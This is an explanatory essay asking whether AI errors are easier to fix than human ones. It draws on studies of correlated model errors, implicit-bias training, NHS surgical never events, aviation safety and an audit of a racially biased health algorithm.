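# Are AI errors easier to fix than human errors? Repair once for every copy, weighed against shared failure

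## The claim that machine errors can be fixed once

A developer trains one artificial intelligence (AI) model, and many organisations, such as hospitals, banks and car fleets, run copies of it or products that other firms have built on it. Because the copies are the same software, they tend to make the same errors. Human professionals have less in common. Doctors, for example, train in different places and have different habits, so when one misreads a chart, most of the others do not.

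Because copies of an AI system are alike, some argue that their errors are more dangerous, since a single defect can do harm everywhere at once. Others argue that the errors are less lasting, since a developer can correct every copy with one repair, while each person has to unlearn a mistake separately. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021) makes both points about large general-purpose models that other developers adapt to their own ends. An improvement to such a model can benefit every system built on it, but they all inherit its flaws too.

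The job applicant Kyle Behm was harmed by a shared failure. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) retells Cathy O'Neil's account of how employer after employer turned him down, until he learned that all of them used the same hiring algorithm, which had seemingly picked up on his mental health condition. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that a shared algorithm can do harm even without such a defect. When many decision-makers adopt one algorithm, their collective decisions can get worse even though the algorithm is more accurate for any one of them alone, because they lose the benefit of several independent estimates. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) extends the worry to AI agents, which are programs that act on a user's behalf. If a few similar models power most agents, the agents will share biases,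 security holes and ways of failing.

Buying from different suppliers does not remove the overlap in errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 language models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models both erred, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance, and more accurate models agreed more in their errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of about 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three companies' models, and cites earlier work that found a correlation of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. This overlap limits the claim that errors can be fixed once, because when one company repairs its model, another company's model can go on making the same mistake.

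### Mullainathan's two studies

Two early arguments that one repair can fix every copy of a machine concerned self-driving cars and medicine. Templeton (2018), in *The paradox on robocar accidents*, wrote that when a team discovers a mistake by its car, it will find the cause and update the software, after which that mistake "will generally never happen again". When a human driver misjudges a left turn, the next driver can still make the same mistake, though the crash may lead someone to put up a "no left turn" sign. Harari (2018), in *Why Technology Favors Tyranny*, called the machine's advantage "updatability". Someone could update billions of AI doctors about a new medicine in a split second, but nobody can immediately tell every human doctor about it. Harari thought this advantage, together with the machines' ability to communicate with one another, was so large that it might make sense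 to replace all the humans in some lines of work, even if some of them still did the job better.

The economist Sendhil Mullainathan made the clearest early statement of this claim in a newspaper column. *Biased Algorithms Are Easier to Fix Than Biased People* (Mullainathan, 2019) supports the claim by comparing two studies of racial discrimination that he co-wrote.

For one of them, he and the economist Marianne Bertrand answered real job advertisements with fictitious résumés, half of which had distinctively black names. Résumés with white names drew 50% more calls to interview. *Discrimination by Algorithm and People* (Mullainathan, 2019), a talk given some months before the column, puts the rates for résumés that showed more skill at about 10.7% for white names and 6.7% for black ones. The column describes the work as laborious. The researchers collected advertisements every day, faxed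 résumés, set up telephone numbers with voice mail, and waited months for a single data point. In the end they knew that employers discriminated on average, but they could not say whether any particular firm had done so.

The other study audited an algorithm that American health systems used to select patients for extra care. The algorithm understated how ill black patients were because its makers had used medical spending to measure sickness. Detecting the bias was a statistical exercise. The researchers could in effect test what the program would do with a given patient, repeat the test hundreds of thousands of times, and compare the results by race. A hiring manager who is asked "what would you have done if the name had been Jamal?" may not know the answer, or may lie. The researchers could also inspect the cause of the bias, because anyone who builds such a program has to specify what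 it should predict.

The researchers then built a prototype without the bias, and so did the manufacturer, which had not intended the bias. Mullainathan saw no comparable remedy for the hiring managers, because training against implicit bias appears to have a modest effect at best. He closed with a childhood family photograph in which his relatives' faces barely showed because someone had calibrated the equipment for white skin. He wrote that it is much easier to fix a camera that does not register dark skin than a photographer who fails to see dark-skinned people.

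The health algorithm and the hiring managers both made systematic errors, but only the algorithm's had a single cause in one place. Although the managers were biased in the same direction, each held that bias separately, so correcting one manager would not have changed the others.

Mullainathan's optimism depended on regulation. In an earlier paper, he, Kleinberg, Ludwig and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein had argued that algorithms make it far easier to know whether discrimination has occurred, provided the right safeguards are in place. In the column, he wrote that firms would have to store the data they use to build and test an algorithm, and that a well-funded agency would need trained auditors to examine it. He wrote that the United States did not have such regulation.

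Replies came within days. Axios' *A tug-of-war over biased AI* (2019) described a split between "bias-fixers", who think better mathematics can remove prejudice from the systems, and "bias-blockers", who want AI kept out of some decisions altogether. The researcher Abeba Birhane, speaking for the second view, asked whether a given tool was necessary at all. Mullainathan's talk partly answers this. He said that when Amazon dropped a résumé-screening program over claims that it was sexist, the hiring process from which the program had learned its sexism remained in place. Fortune (2019), reporting on a review of 19 sellers of hiring software, raised a more practical doubt. It granted that an algorithm should be easier to adjust than a person, but said that for hiring "it's not that simple". The computer scientist Manish Raghavan, who led the review, pointed out that a program that recommends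 more people does not necessarily recommend the right ones.

### What the terms mean

The argument depends on a few distinctions that everyday talk about "mistakes" tends to blur.

| Term | Meaning | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Systematic error | An error that a system makes every time the same kind of input arises, because of one underlying cause | A kitchen scale reads 20 grams too high whatever lies on it |
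| Idiosyncratic error | An error particular to one person or occasion, with no cause shared across decision-makers | A tired cashier gives one customer the wrong change |
| Correlated errors | Errors that tend to occur together across copies or models, so that when one is wrong the others are likely to be wrong too | Pupils who used the same misprinted textbook all give the same wrong date |
| Fault | The defect in the system | A cookery book has "tablespoon" of salt where it should have "teaspoon" |
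| Failure | One occasion on which the defect produces a wrong result | One inedible cake |
| Patch | Any change meant to remove a known fault: retraining, an edit to the model, a rule or filter around it, a new instruction, or a limit on where it operates | The publisher sends out a correction slip |
| Exposure window | The time from a fault's first presence in use until a working patch has reached every copy | The months from publication until the last owner of the book has pasted in the slip |

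Safety engineers have a term that includes the idea of a lasting repair. Electropedia's *systematic failure* (2014), an entry in an international dictionary of electrical terms, defines it as a failure that follows deterministically from a certain cause and can be eliminated only by changing the design, the manufacturing process, the operating procedures or something similar. Asking the operator to take more care with the same faulty design would not count as such a change.

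A fault can also sit in a system for years without causing a failure. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) calls such a fault dormant until some input activates it. It adds that most of the faults that remain in large, complex software are "elusive", meaning that they appear only under rare combinations of circumstances that engineers struggle to reproduce.

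Both humans and machines make systematic and idiosyncratic errors. Hedden and Raghavan note that human errors correlate too. Hiring managers tend to overrate attractive candidates and underrate those who speak with a foreign accent. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) gave several 2025 models the same tasks, usually at least 30 times each, and split the resulting error into a consistent part and a part that varied between attempts. The varying share grew as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Some of a model's errors on long tasks therefore seem more like one-off slips than repeated faults, and an engineer who reruns the task may not see the same failure again. Combining several attempts reduced the varying share, so these errors can be remedied, though not by removing one traceable cause.

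### Five conditions

"Fix it once" compresses a sequence of events. For a repair to serve every copy, all of the following must hold:

1. Someone notices the fault.
2. Someone traces the failures to their cause.
3. The patch removes the fault, and not only the example that revealed it.
4. The patch reaches every copy.
5. The patch does not lapse, and it does not create new faults.

The early statements of the case don't support all these conditions equally well. Mullainathan's evidence is strongest on noticing and tracing errors. Hedden and Raghavan, who find most of the common objections to shared algorithms weaker than critics suppose, support that part of the argument. If one algorithm ranks all the candidates, an unfair result can be traced directly to that ranking, whereas with many algorithms the result also depends on how they interact and which firm hires first. Mullainathan offers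 less evidence on distribution. In the talk, he described a corrected health algorithm that the manufacturer was going to start rolling out. The column, almost nine months later, mentions prototypes and an offer of free help that many health systems accepted. Neither account shows that a correction reached every hospital that used the program. Harari says much about how fast an update can be distributed but nothing about whether it is right.

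Templeton conceded that if a neural network makes a car's driving decisions, retraining it after a crash might fix only a very narrow case. In a comment below the article, a reader named Mark Dionne added that a team can rerun millions of saved scenarios after retraining but cannot prove that no new bugs have emerged. Templeton replied that only the more naive teams would run an entire car on neural networks. That reply does not apply to language models, which are entirely neural networks.

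A complete and lasting repair requires every condition to hold, so modest doubts about each add up. If each held nine times in ten, independently of the others, about 59 faults in a hundred would be repaired completely and lastingly. Some of the repairs to the other 41 would still prevent harm by reaching most copies or blocking most failures.

### Rates over time

The claim concerns how error rates change, so it does not require the machine to be better than people when it goes into service. Suppose that human staff make 10 serious errors every year in some task, while an AI system makes 15 in its first year and patches then cut its yearly errors by a fifth each year. The system makes 12 errors in its second year and 9.6 in its third, which is below the human rate, but its total since the start stays above the human total until the sixth year. A machine can therefore make fewer errors per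 year than people do for some time before its total falls below theirs. The figures are invented, and in practice patches may not reduce errors steadily and human error rates may not stay constant.

### Two meanings of "tail"

People who have doubts about repairing faults one by one often appeal to "the tail". The term has two meanings here, and each causes a different problem.

A system has a long tail of rare faults when a very large number of faults, each seldom seen, together cause a substantial share of its failures. Each patch then prevents only a small fraction of those failures. Running many copies helps expose rare faults, because a million copies that each handle ten cases a day will meet a one-in-ten-million case about once a day, while a single person working at that pace would wait about 2,700 years for it. But somebody still has to recognise the failure when it occurs, and however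 many faults are fixed, other rare ones may remain.

Losses are fat-tailed when a few extreme events account for much or most of the total. Flood damage is an example, since one year's claims can exceed those of the previous thirty. Even a small number of faults can cause such losses, and if the enormous loss occurs during the exposure window, before the fault is patched, the patch can only prevent a repetition. A long tail of faults and fat-tailed losses can occur separately. A program that misspells thousands of rare surnames has a long tail of faults but no large losses, while one well-understood fault in power grid control software could black out a country.

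Shared failure makes extreme events more likely even when the average number of errors stays the same. Take a thousand decision-makers, each wrong on 1% of cases. If they err independently, about ten of them are wrong on any given case. If they are identical copies, all thousand are wrong on one case in a hundred and none is wrong on the rest. The average is ten either way, but an institution that can absorb ten bad decisions may not survive a thousand at once. Separate models also fail together more often than their pairwise similarity would suggest. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), all 67 models failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%, while the correlations between pairs predicted 2.3%. The estimate is rough because it rests on only 17 such problems, and it doesn't measure how much is lost when every model fails.

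## How far human errors recur, and what reduces them

The argument that AI errors are easier to fix rests partly on the claim that, when people make errors, a correction reaches only one person at a time. If so, human errors should continue at much the same rate each year, while a machine's errors decline with each patch. Some human errors do persist. Staff in English hospitals still cut, inject or operate in the wrong place, or on the wrong patient, more than 150 times a year, despite national rules meant to prevent it. Other human errors have become far rarer, usually because an organisation changed how people work.

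### Bias and noise

*Noise* (Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, 2021) drew attention to a kind of human error that gets less notice than bias. Bias is error in a shared direction, as when every valuer in a firm prices houses too high. Noise is scatter in judgments, and it arises both between people and within one person. Two judges in the same courthouse give different sentences for the same crime, and one doctor may decide differently in the morning and in the afternoon.

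The two add up in a simple way. If one measures error by its average square, then

average squared error = bias² + noise²,

where noise is the standard deviation of the judgments. Suppose a firm's estimates are 10 units too high on average, with a standard deviation of 20. The average squared error is 100 + 400 = 500, and a perfect cure for the bias would still leave 400 of it.

To measure noise, researchers give many professionals the same cases and see how far their answers differ. Conversable Economist's *Bias has been overestimated at the expense of noise* (2019) quotes Kahneman's account of one such "noise audit" at an insurance company. About 50 underwriters who specialized in insuring financial firms against fraud priced a set of realistic, routine cases. For each pair of underwriters, the researchers divided the difference between their premiums by the average of the two. The median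 result was 55%, according to strategy+business' *How noisy is your company*, as between premiums of $7,250 and $12,750. Claims adjusters differed by 43% over identical claims. Kahneman and his two coauthors also asked 828 senior executives in various industries how much variation they expected in expert judgments, and the median answer was 10%. Criminal sentencing is about as noisy as the insurance judgments. In a study described in Next Big Idea Club's *Noise*, the average sentence was seven years, and two judges chosen at random differed by three and a half years.

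Noise is hard to repair because it has no single cause. A manager who tells the underwriter with the highest prices to charge less changes one person's prices and leaves the other 49 as far apart as before. The company can reduce noise more by giving all the underwriters a common formula or by averaging several independent estimates. Both remedies change the procedure, so no one has to find out why a particular underwriter went wrong.

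### Correcting people one at a time

Individuals do learn from correction, as most drivers in Austin seem to after a fine for passing a stopped school bus. But a surgeon cannot copy a skill into a colleague, who has to learn it through training and practice. Trained people also leave. If a hospital ward trained all its staff today and then lost 15% of those remaining each year, about half would be left after four years.

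Many errors do not come from a lack of knowledge. The *Sentinel Event Data 2024 Annual Review* (2025) covers serious incidents reported to the Joint Commission, the main accreditor of American hospitals. The commission's specialists identified 1,520 contributing factors in hospitals' own analyses of 127 operations that involved the wrong site, patient, procedure or implant. Staff not following policy made up 12% of these factors. Another 10% involved staff skipping or cutting short the "time-out", a pause before the operation in which the team confirms the patient and the plan, and 9% involved someone fixing on one task and losing sight of the rest. Only 3% involved staff who lacked the competence to recognise that something was irregular. Most of these teams presumably knew the rule they broke, so telling them again would do little to prevent the next lapse of attention.

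Training against bias is the most closely studied attempt to correct people directly. *A Brief Online Implicit Bias Intervention for School Mental Health Clinicians* cites a meta-analysis of nearly 500 studies that tried to change implicit bias, the associations people hold without intending to. The effects were typically small to moderate, and most of the studies tested a single laboratory session whose effects did not last. *Performance-related feedback as a strategy to overcome spontaneous occupational stereotypes* describes a direct comparison of 17 ways to reduce implicit racial prejudice. Nine worked at first, but none still had an effect when researchers tested people again several hours to several days later.

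The best result on the other side comes from a programme that treats bias as a habit to break. *Developing scientifically validated bias and diversity trainings that work* describes its first trial, in which researchers randomly assigned 91 students to the training or a control group. The trained students' scores on a test of implicit bias fell and were still lower eight weeks later, while the control group's did not change. Eight weeks is a long follow-up in this literature, though short compared with a career. Two larger trials repeated another finding from the first, that training made people more aware of their own bias and more concerned about it.

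Evidence from workplaces is thinner. *Interventions designed to reduce implicit prejudices and implicit stereotypes* reviewed attempts outside the laboratory, found many of them ineffective, and could not identify one reliable enough for practical use. *Eliminating Explicit and Implicit Biases in Health Care* found 25 studies, of which 72% had no control group and none took place in a clinic. Three followed people for three to six months, and one of those three noted a lasting benefit. *Self-reported impacts one year after a brief health equity/implicit bias course* found that 75% of the clinicians who answered a survey a year after a short course reported some impact on their teaching or practice. Fewer than half of those invited answered, and they were judging themselves.

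Nearly all of this research measures attitudes or test scores. *Tackling healthcare providers bias* found that only 6.3% of the studies it reviewed measured patient outcomes. The research is therefore weak evidence either way about whether training changes real decisions. It does support Mullainathan's narrower point that nobody has a training session that reliably fixes one person, let alone a profession. An employer might do better to change the task, for instance by hiding applicants' names from whoever draws up the shortlist, although the same bias could return at the interview.

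### Surgical errors that continue

Since 2009, England's National Health Service has used a list of "never events", serious incidents that should not happen if hospitals follow national safety guidance, believing that compulsory reporting and response would reduce these errors. In 2015 it published national standards for surgery and other invasive procedures and told hospitals to write local rules based on them. A professional body revised the standards in 2023.

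The errors have continued. The final count for 2022/23 comes from NHS England's *Never Events* (2025). Provisional counts for the following years come from NHS England's *Provisional publication of Never Events* (2024), Whittaker's *Woman who wrongly had part of spine removed* (2025), and NHS England (2026).

| Year, April to March | All never events | Wrong-site surgery | Objects left in patients |
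|---|---|---|---|
| 2022/23 | 401 | 178 | 100 |
| 2023/24 | 370 | 179 | 81 |
| 2024/25 | 403 | 185 | just over a quarter of the total |
| 2025/26 | 403 | 166 | 121 |

NHS England (2026) counted 93 more never events from April to June 2026, including 44 cases of wrong-site surgery and 20 of retained objects. Wrong-site surgery also covers injections, nerve blocks and operations intended for another patient. The retained objects include swabs, needles and the guide wires that doctors use to insert tubes.

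These figures show the trend only roughly. Provisional counts can change as hospitals investigate; the 2022/23 count was 384 when Whittaker reported it and later rose to 401. NHS England has also altered the list and warns against comparing its totals with those of earlier periods. The table gives the number of events, not the rate per operation, so if hospitals operated more each year, a flat count would mean that each operation had become safer. Still, the figures don't suggest that this kind of error is disappearing.

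American numbers are similar but are even weaker evidence, because hospitals report to the Joint Commission voluntarily and the Commission itself warns against inferring a trend from its data. It received reports of 94 wrong surgeries in 2020, 118 in 2021, 89 in 2022, 112 in 2023 and 127 in 2024. It counted 119 objects left inside patients in 2024, and OR Manager, a trade publication for operating-theatre managers, gives 120 for 2016.

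One error on the English list did nearly disappear. Staff sometimes connected patients who needed oxygen to ordinary medical air instead. According to NHS England (2024), hospitals reported 50 such misconnections in 2018/19 and 8 in 2022/23. Provisional counts since then include 3 for 2023/24 and 1 for 2025/26. A national safety alert had told hospitals to buy equipment that did not need piped air, throw away nearly all the flowmeters that delivered it, and cap the unused outlets. Where the flowmeters are gone, staff cannot make this mistake even when they are tired.

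NHS England explains the difference between this case and surgery with a ranking that safety engineers call the hierarchy of controls. The most effective control is removing the hazard. The next two are replacing it with something less dangerous and redesigning equipment or surroundings so that the error is hard to make. Checklists, memory aids, training and a colleague's review rank lower because they depend on people using them every time, and general advice to be careful ranks lowest. NHS England found that the never events that had become less common mostly had controls from the top three levels, while those whose prevention relied on behaviour, including wrong-site surgery, wrong implants and retained objects, had stayed "relatively static".

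A well-designed tool can still fail to prevent errors if people have to remember to use it. Special insulin syringes make the right dose easy to measure, but overdoses given with the wrong syringe numbered 7 in 2022/23, 6 in 2023/24 and 13 in 2025/26. These numbers are small, but they did not fall overall.

When NHS England asked for views on its Never Events system, 8% of respondents thought it was effective and 66% thought it was unfit for purpose, according to *Never Events framework* (2025). The organisation concluded that in most cases the system had failed to make patients safer, and it is now looking for a replacement. It had already acknowledged that some of these events happen even when staff follow all the rules.

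### A checklist that worked, and an attempt to repeat it

Well-known evidence that behaviour can change on a large scale comes from a programme in Michigan's intensive care units. Doctors in intensive care insert central lines, tubes that run into a large vein and can let bacteria into the blood. The programme asked staff to clean their hands, disinfect the patient's skin with chlorhexidine, use full sterile coverings, prefer a vein below the collarbone, and remove any line the patient no longer needed.

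*An intervention to decrease catheter-related bloodstream infections in the ICU* (2006) compared infection rates before and after the programme began in 103 intensive care units, over 375,757 days of catheter use. The mean rate fell from 7.7 infections per 1,000 catheter-days to 1.4 after 16 to 18 months. The median fell from 2.7 to zero within three months, so at least half the units then had no infections in a three-month period. A statistical model of the same data gave an overall reduction of 66%, smaller than the fall in the raw averages. *Sustaining reductions in catheter related bloodstream infections in Michigan intensive care units* (Pronovost, Goeschel and Colantuoni, 2010) found that the lower rates persisted for another 18 months.

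The original study had no control group, so infections might have fallen anyway. Later research makes that less likely to be the full explanation. *Explaining Matching Michigan* (Dixon-Woods, Leslie and colleagues, 2013) cites a randomised trial elsewhere in which hospitals using the programme improved faster than the general trend. It also cites a comparison in which deaths in hospital fell more in 95 Michigan hospitals than in 364 others nearby, though deaths within 30 days did not differ significantly.

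England then tried to repeat the result in more than 200 intensive care units between 2009 and 2011. The final rate in adult units was 1.48 infections per 1,000 patient-days with a central line, almost exactly Michigan's. But the units joined in stages, so researchers could compare those in the programme with those still waiting. Infection rates fell just as fast in the waiting units, and also outside intensive care, which the programme did not target. *Matching Michigan*, the main report of the results, concluded that the fall was probably part of a wider improvement across the health service.

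Dixon-Woods and her colleagues spent about 910 hours watching staff at work, mostly in 17 of the participating units. One unit transformed its practice in response to the programme, five stepped up what they were already doing, and eleven changed little. The five practices were already familiar in England, where they had been government policy since 2007, and some staff regarded the programme as one more order from above. Michigan's units had met every six months and stayed in constant contact, whereas the English teams attended two training events and mostly did not meet again.

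Infections fell steeply in England, even though its result can look like a failure of human learning. *Bloodstream Infections in Critical Care Units in England* puts the drop in adult units at 60%, while noting that hospitals varied a good deal in how they detected and reported infections. Researchers could not show that this particular programme had caused the drop. A hospital can copy a checklist as easily as a developer copies a file, but whether staff use it depends on things nobody can copy, such as local leaders, the unit's history and who is asking.

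### Flying and anaesthesia

Airlines have a much longer record of improvement. Arnold Barnett, an MIT statistician, and Jan Reig Torra calculated in 2024 that the worldwide risk of death for an airline passenger had fallen about 97%, from one in 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–2022. Some of the fall comes from more reliable engines and better weather forecasts, so it does not measure human error alone. But human error was a large part of the problem, and the industry addressed it partly through equipment and training. After crews had repeatedly flown sound aircraft into the ground, American regulators in the 1970s required large airliners to carry a device that warns of approaching terrain. Airlines also began to train crews to question a captain's mistakes.

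Aviation comes closer than most human work to repairing an error once for everyone. Investigators look for the cause of a crash, publish their findings, and recommend changes, which regulators can require of every airline they oversee. Surgical teams investigate their errors too, but each hospital writes its own rules.

Anaesthesia went through similar changes. Manufacturers gave cylinders of different gases different fittings, so that staff could not easily attach the wrong one, and from the 1980s hospitals adopted monitors that sound an alarm when a patient's oxygen level drops. *To Err Is Human*, a 1999 report by the US Institute of Medicine, put deaths from anaesthesia at about two in 10,000 in the early 1980s and about one in 200,000 to 300,000 by the time it was written. The anaesthetist Robert Lagasse disputed this in 2002 and estimated the rate at nearer one in 13,000. Much of the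 disagreement is over which deaths to blame on the anaesthetic, so anaesthesia is a useful example of how to redesign risky work, but the number of lives the redesign saved is uncertain.

### Human errors with a shared cause

These improvements were possible because many human errors are systematic. In the Second World War, American pilots repeatedly raised the wheels after landing when they meant to raise the wing flaps. The psychologist Alphonse Chapanis noticed that the two controls were side by side and looked alike. He attached a small wheel to the wheel control and a flap-shaped wedge to the flap control, and the mistake almost stopped. Each pilot might have called the error a slip, but the slips had a common cause in the cockpit's design, and a cheap change could remove it from every aircraft of that type.

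Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, write that many safeguards depend on human errors being predictable. People tend to err at the edge of what they know, or when they are tired or distracted, so an organisation can guess where to put a check. Casinos rotate their dealers because people who repeat a task for too long make mistakes. Hospital staff write on the limb that needs surgery and count the instruments afterwards, and bookkeepers enter each sum twice. Schneier and Sanders thought language models' errors were harder to anticipate, since a model might be as likely to fail on an easy question as on a hard one and sound equally confident either way.

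Two of their examples, marking limbs and counting instruments, guard against the two most common never events in England, so a familiar safeguard does not guarantee that an error will stop. Still, a fair comparison between people and machines should include the safeguards each has. People already work with safeguards built up over centuries. An organisation that replaces staff with an AI system loses some of the benefit of those safeguards, because a check designed for tired people may not catch software's errors.

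Human and machine repair therefore differ in degree, and much of the difference is in how long a fix takes to arrive. Fixes to human work often depend on many people. England's Care Quality Commission, which inspects hospitals, found in 2018 that some hospitals circulated safety alerts to raise awareness without taking the action the alerts required. Others left individual teams to make the changes separately, so the teams duplicated work and left the most effective steps unfinished. Even the successful repair of the oxygen error took years. The first alert went out in 2016, but hospitals reported 50 misconnections in 2018. Another national alert on removing the risk followed in 2021. Between April and June 2026, English hospitals still reported two patients connected to air instead of oxygen.

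## Finding a shared error and tracing its cause

Many copies of an AI together run into a rare fault much sooner than one person would. How soon the developer learns of it also depends on how often people report failures.

### How copies pool their experience

Suppose that a fault makes a system fail once in every 1/λ hours of use, on average. If n copies each run for u hours a day, together they fail n·u·λ times a day. If people report a share ρ of those failures to the developer, the expected wait for k reports is

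wait in days = k / (n · u · λ · ρ).

If a fault occurs in a situation that arises once in 100,000 hours of work, a person who works 2,000 hours a year would encounter that situation about once in 50 years, which is longer than most careers. But 3,000 copies of a system, each running 20 hours a day, work a total of 60,000 hours daily and would encounter it about every 1.7 days. If people report one failure in ten, the developer would receive a report about every 17 days. An engineer who needs five reports to see the pattern would wait about 12 weeks.

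These are averages. Even if failures occur at random and at a steady rate, there is about a 5% chance that no report arrives in the first 50 days. Many faults don't occur at a steady rate. For example, a snowstorm might trigger the same fault in hundreds of cars in one morning.

Pooling shortens the wait for a report, but it does not reduce the number of failures that people suffer for each report. If people report 10% of failures, that number is ten, whatever the size of the fleet. Ten failures take 17 days with 3,000 copies and four hours with 300,000. A larger fleet also fails more often while engineers look for the cause. If they need 30 days after the first report, a fleet of 3,000 copies will have another 18 failures in that time, and a fleet of 300,000 will have another 1,800.

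People can pool experience too. Three thousand employees who each work 2,000 hours a year would together meet this situation 60 times a year, or about every six days. The copies meet it more often only because they work longer hours. Their main advantage is that all the reports point to one cause. When 60 employees mishandle a situation, one may be tired, another badly trained and a third misled by a confusing form, so a manager may have 60 separate problems to investigate. An engineer with 60 reports about one version of a program can look for what the inputs had in common.

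The formula holds only if reports reach someone who can use them. Sometimes an outsider has to detect the error, as when cameras on school buses recorded robotaxis illegally passing them. Even after an error is reported, diagnosis can be slow, as it was when Anthropic searched for the faults in its programming tool Claude Code in 2026.

### Experiments on a decision

Software also lets investigators experiment on a decision after someone has questioned it. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) examines what this means for screening decisions, such as whom to hire, admit to college or hold in jail before trial. It distinguishes two programs that people often confuse. The "trainer" takes past data and a goal, such as finding salespeople who will bring in the most revenue, and produces the "screener", which scores each new applicant.

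Investigators can find out which data the trainer received and which outcome its makers chose as the goal. They can also change one detail of an application and run the screener again, the kind of test that Mullainathan contrasted with questioning a hiring manager. The psychological research that Kleinberg and colleagues cite suggests that even an honest manager's answer may be unreliable, because people often make up reasons for their choices afterwards without knowing it.

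Investigators can trace an algorithm's error without understanding its code. Kleinberg and colleagues accept that nobody can tell what an algorithm will do by reading it, which they describe as a mathematical impossibility as well as a limit on human understanding, so one has to run it. But an investigator who wants to know why a firm hires fewer women can check the possible sources in turn. The screening algorithm may use gender directly, the goal chosen for it or the available data may put women at a disadvantage, or it may predict badly. If none of these explains the gap, the cause may lie outside the hiring process, such as in unequal schooling.

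A year later, the same four authors attributed the advantage to specificity in *Algorithms as Discrimination Detectors* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2020). People who build an algorithm have to spell out choices that a human decision-maker can leave vague, and investigators can then test those choices. The 2020 paper also says that algorithms, as organisations now use them, can increase the risk of discrimination. The 2019 paper warns that without the record-keeping Mullainathan's column called for, discrimination could become even harder to detect.

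Auditors can also find bias in human decisions if they have good records. *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2026) proposes a statistical method that works on both. It flags decisions that favour members of one group over similarly qualified members of another, regardless of intent. People and algorithms differ more after the bias is found, because an auditor cannot change one factor in a hiring department's judgment and rerun the year's decisions, as they could with an algorithm.

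The other qualification is that investigators can question a screener's stated target, but a general-purpose language model that ranks job applicants has no target specific to hiring. Its makers trained it to predict text and then to give answers that people or automatic graders rate well. Investigators can still change a name on a résumé and compare the rankings, but they will learn much less from the model's training objective about why it ranks one applicant above another.

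### The audit of a health algorithm

The audit behind Mullainathan's newspaper column is the most detailed example of finding and tracing a shared fault. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) describes how the commercial program selected patients for a scheme with dedicated nurses and extra appointments. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers apply such tools to about 200 million people in the United States each year.

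The researchers followed primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. Their main sample contained 6,079 patients who identified as black and 43,539 who identified as white. For each patient and year, they had the program's risk score, the insurance data that went into it, and records of later outcomes, including diagnoses, laboratory results and costs. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of risk for the scheme. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their doctors, who decided whether to enrol them.

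Obermeyer and colleagues then compared the health of black and white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. At the same score, black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function, anaemia and cholesterol. The researchers then simulated a list without the bias. They repeatedly replaced a healthier white patient just above the cut-off with a sicker black patient just below it, until the patients on either side were equally ill. The share of black patients among those automatically selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. Mullainathan's slides, *Two Stories of Race and Algorithms*, give a lower corrected share than the published paper.

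The gap arose because the program was designed to predict medical spending. It predicted the next year's spending about equally well for both groups. At the median score, black patients went on to cost $5,147 a year and white patients $4,995. But black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Possible reasons given in the paper include poorer access to care, discrimination by doctors, and distrust of the health system. Because equally ill black patients cost less, a program that predicted spending accurately was bound to understate how ill they were.

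Changing the patient's race and rerunning the program would not have exposed this fault, because the program did not use race and its score could not have changed. Kusner and Loftus (2020) similarly argue in *The long road to fairer algorithms* that experiments that change only a name can underestimate discrimination, because ethnicity is complex and few aspects of it are so easy to alter. The auditors needed an independent measure of health to compare with the scores.

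To confirm the cause, the researchers trained three new programs the same way, on the same kind of data, and changed only the target. They then looked at the patients each program placed above the 97th percentile.

| What the program predicted | Black patients in the highest-risk group | Share of all costs in that group | Share of all active chronic conditions in that group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
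| Avoidable costs, from emergency visits and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the target from total costs to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of black patients on the list. The patients on the new list accounted for less of the spending but more of the illness. Everything else stayed the same, so this is strong evidence that the choice of target caused the error. Still, none of the new programs came close to the 46.5% in the simulation. The simulation used the patients' actual illnesses, while a working program has to predict them from the previous year's data.

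Doctors corrected little of the bias. Of the patients enrolled in the scheme, 19.2% were black. If the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores, the figure would have been 18.3%, a difference that could easily be chance. If it had chosen those with the worst predicted health at each score level, the figure would have been 26.9%. Human review of each case was a weak safeguard here, perhaps because a doctor who sees one patient at a time cannot detect a pattern across thousands.

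After finishing the analysis, the researchers contacted the manufacturer, which repeated it on its own national data for 3,695,943 patients. The manufacturer found that black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. Together they kept the inputs and training process but changed the label, the outcome that the program learns to predict, to an index combining predicted health with predicted cost. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. The paper concludes that "label biases are fixable".

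Later work suggests that investigators can look for this fault with much less data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* tested a tool called AEquity on a sample of 1,024 patients, about 3% of a health insurance dataset, with equal numbers of black and white patients. The tool could identify which of the three targets would lead to the least bias, though the earlier audit had already suggested which targets to compare. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* examines the same problem, looking at how the choice of inputs, as well as the target, affects which patients a program selects.

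The audit supports the claim that one shared fault can be easier to trace than thousands of separate prejudices. It also suggests that noticing the fault can take years, since scores from 2013 already contained the bias and the paper appeared in October 2019. Patients the program passed over would seldom have known they had a score to complain about, so ρ in the formula was close to zero. The researchers succeeded because they had the program's inputs, target and scores, along with the patients' later records. They point out that most such programs are proprietary, so outsiders usually have to infer the cause.

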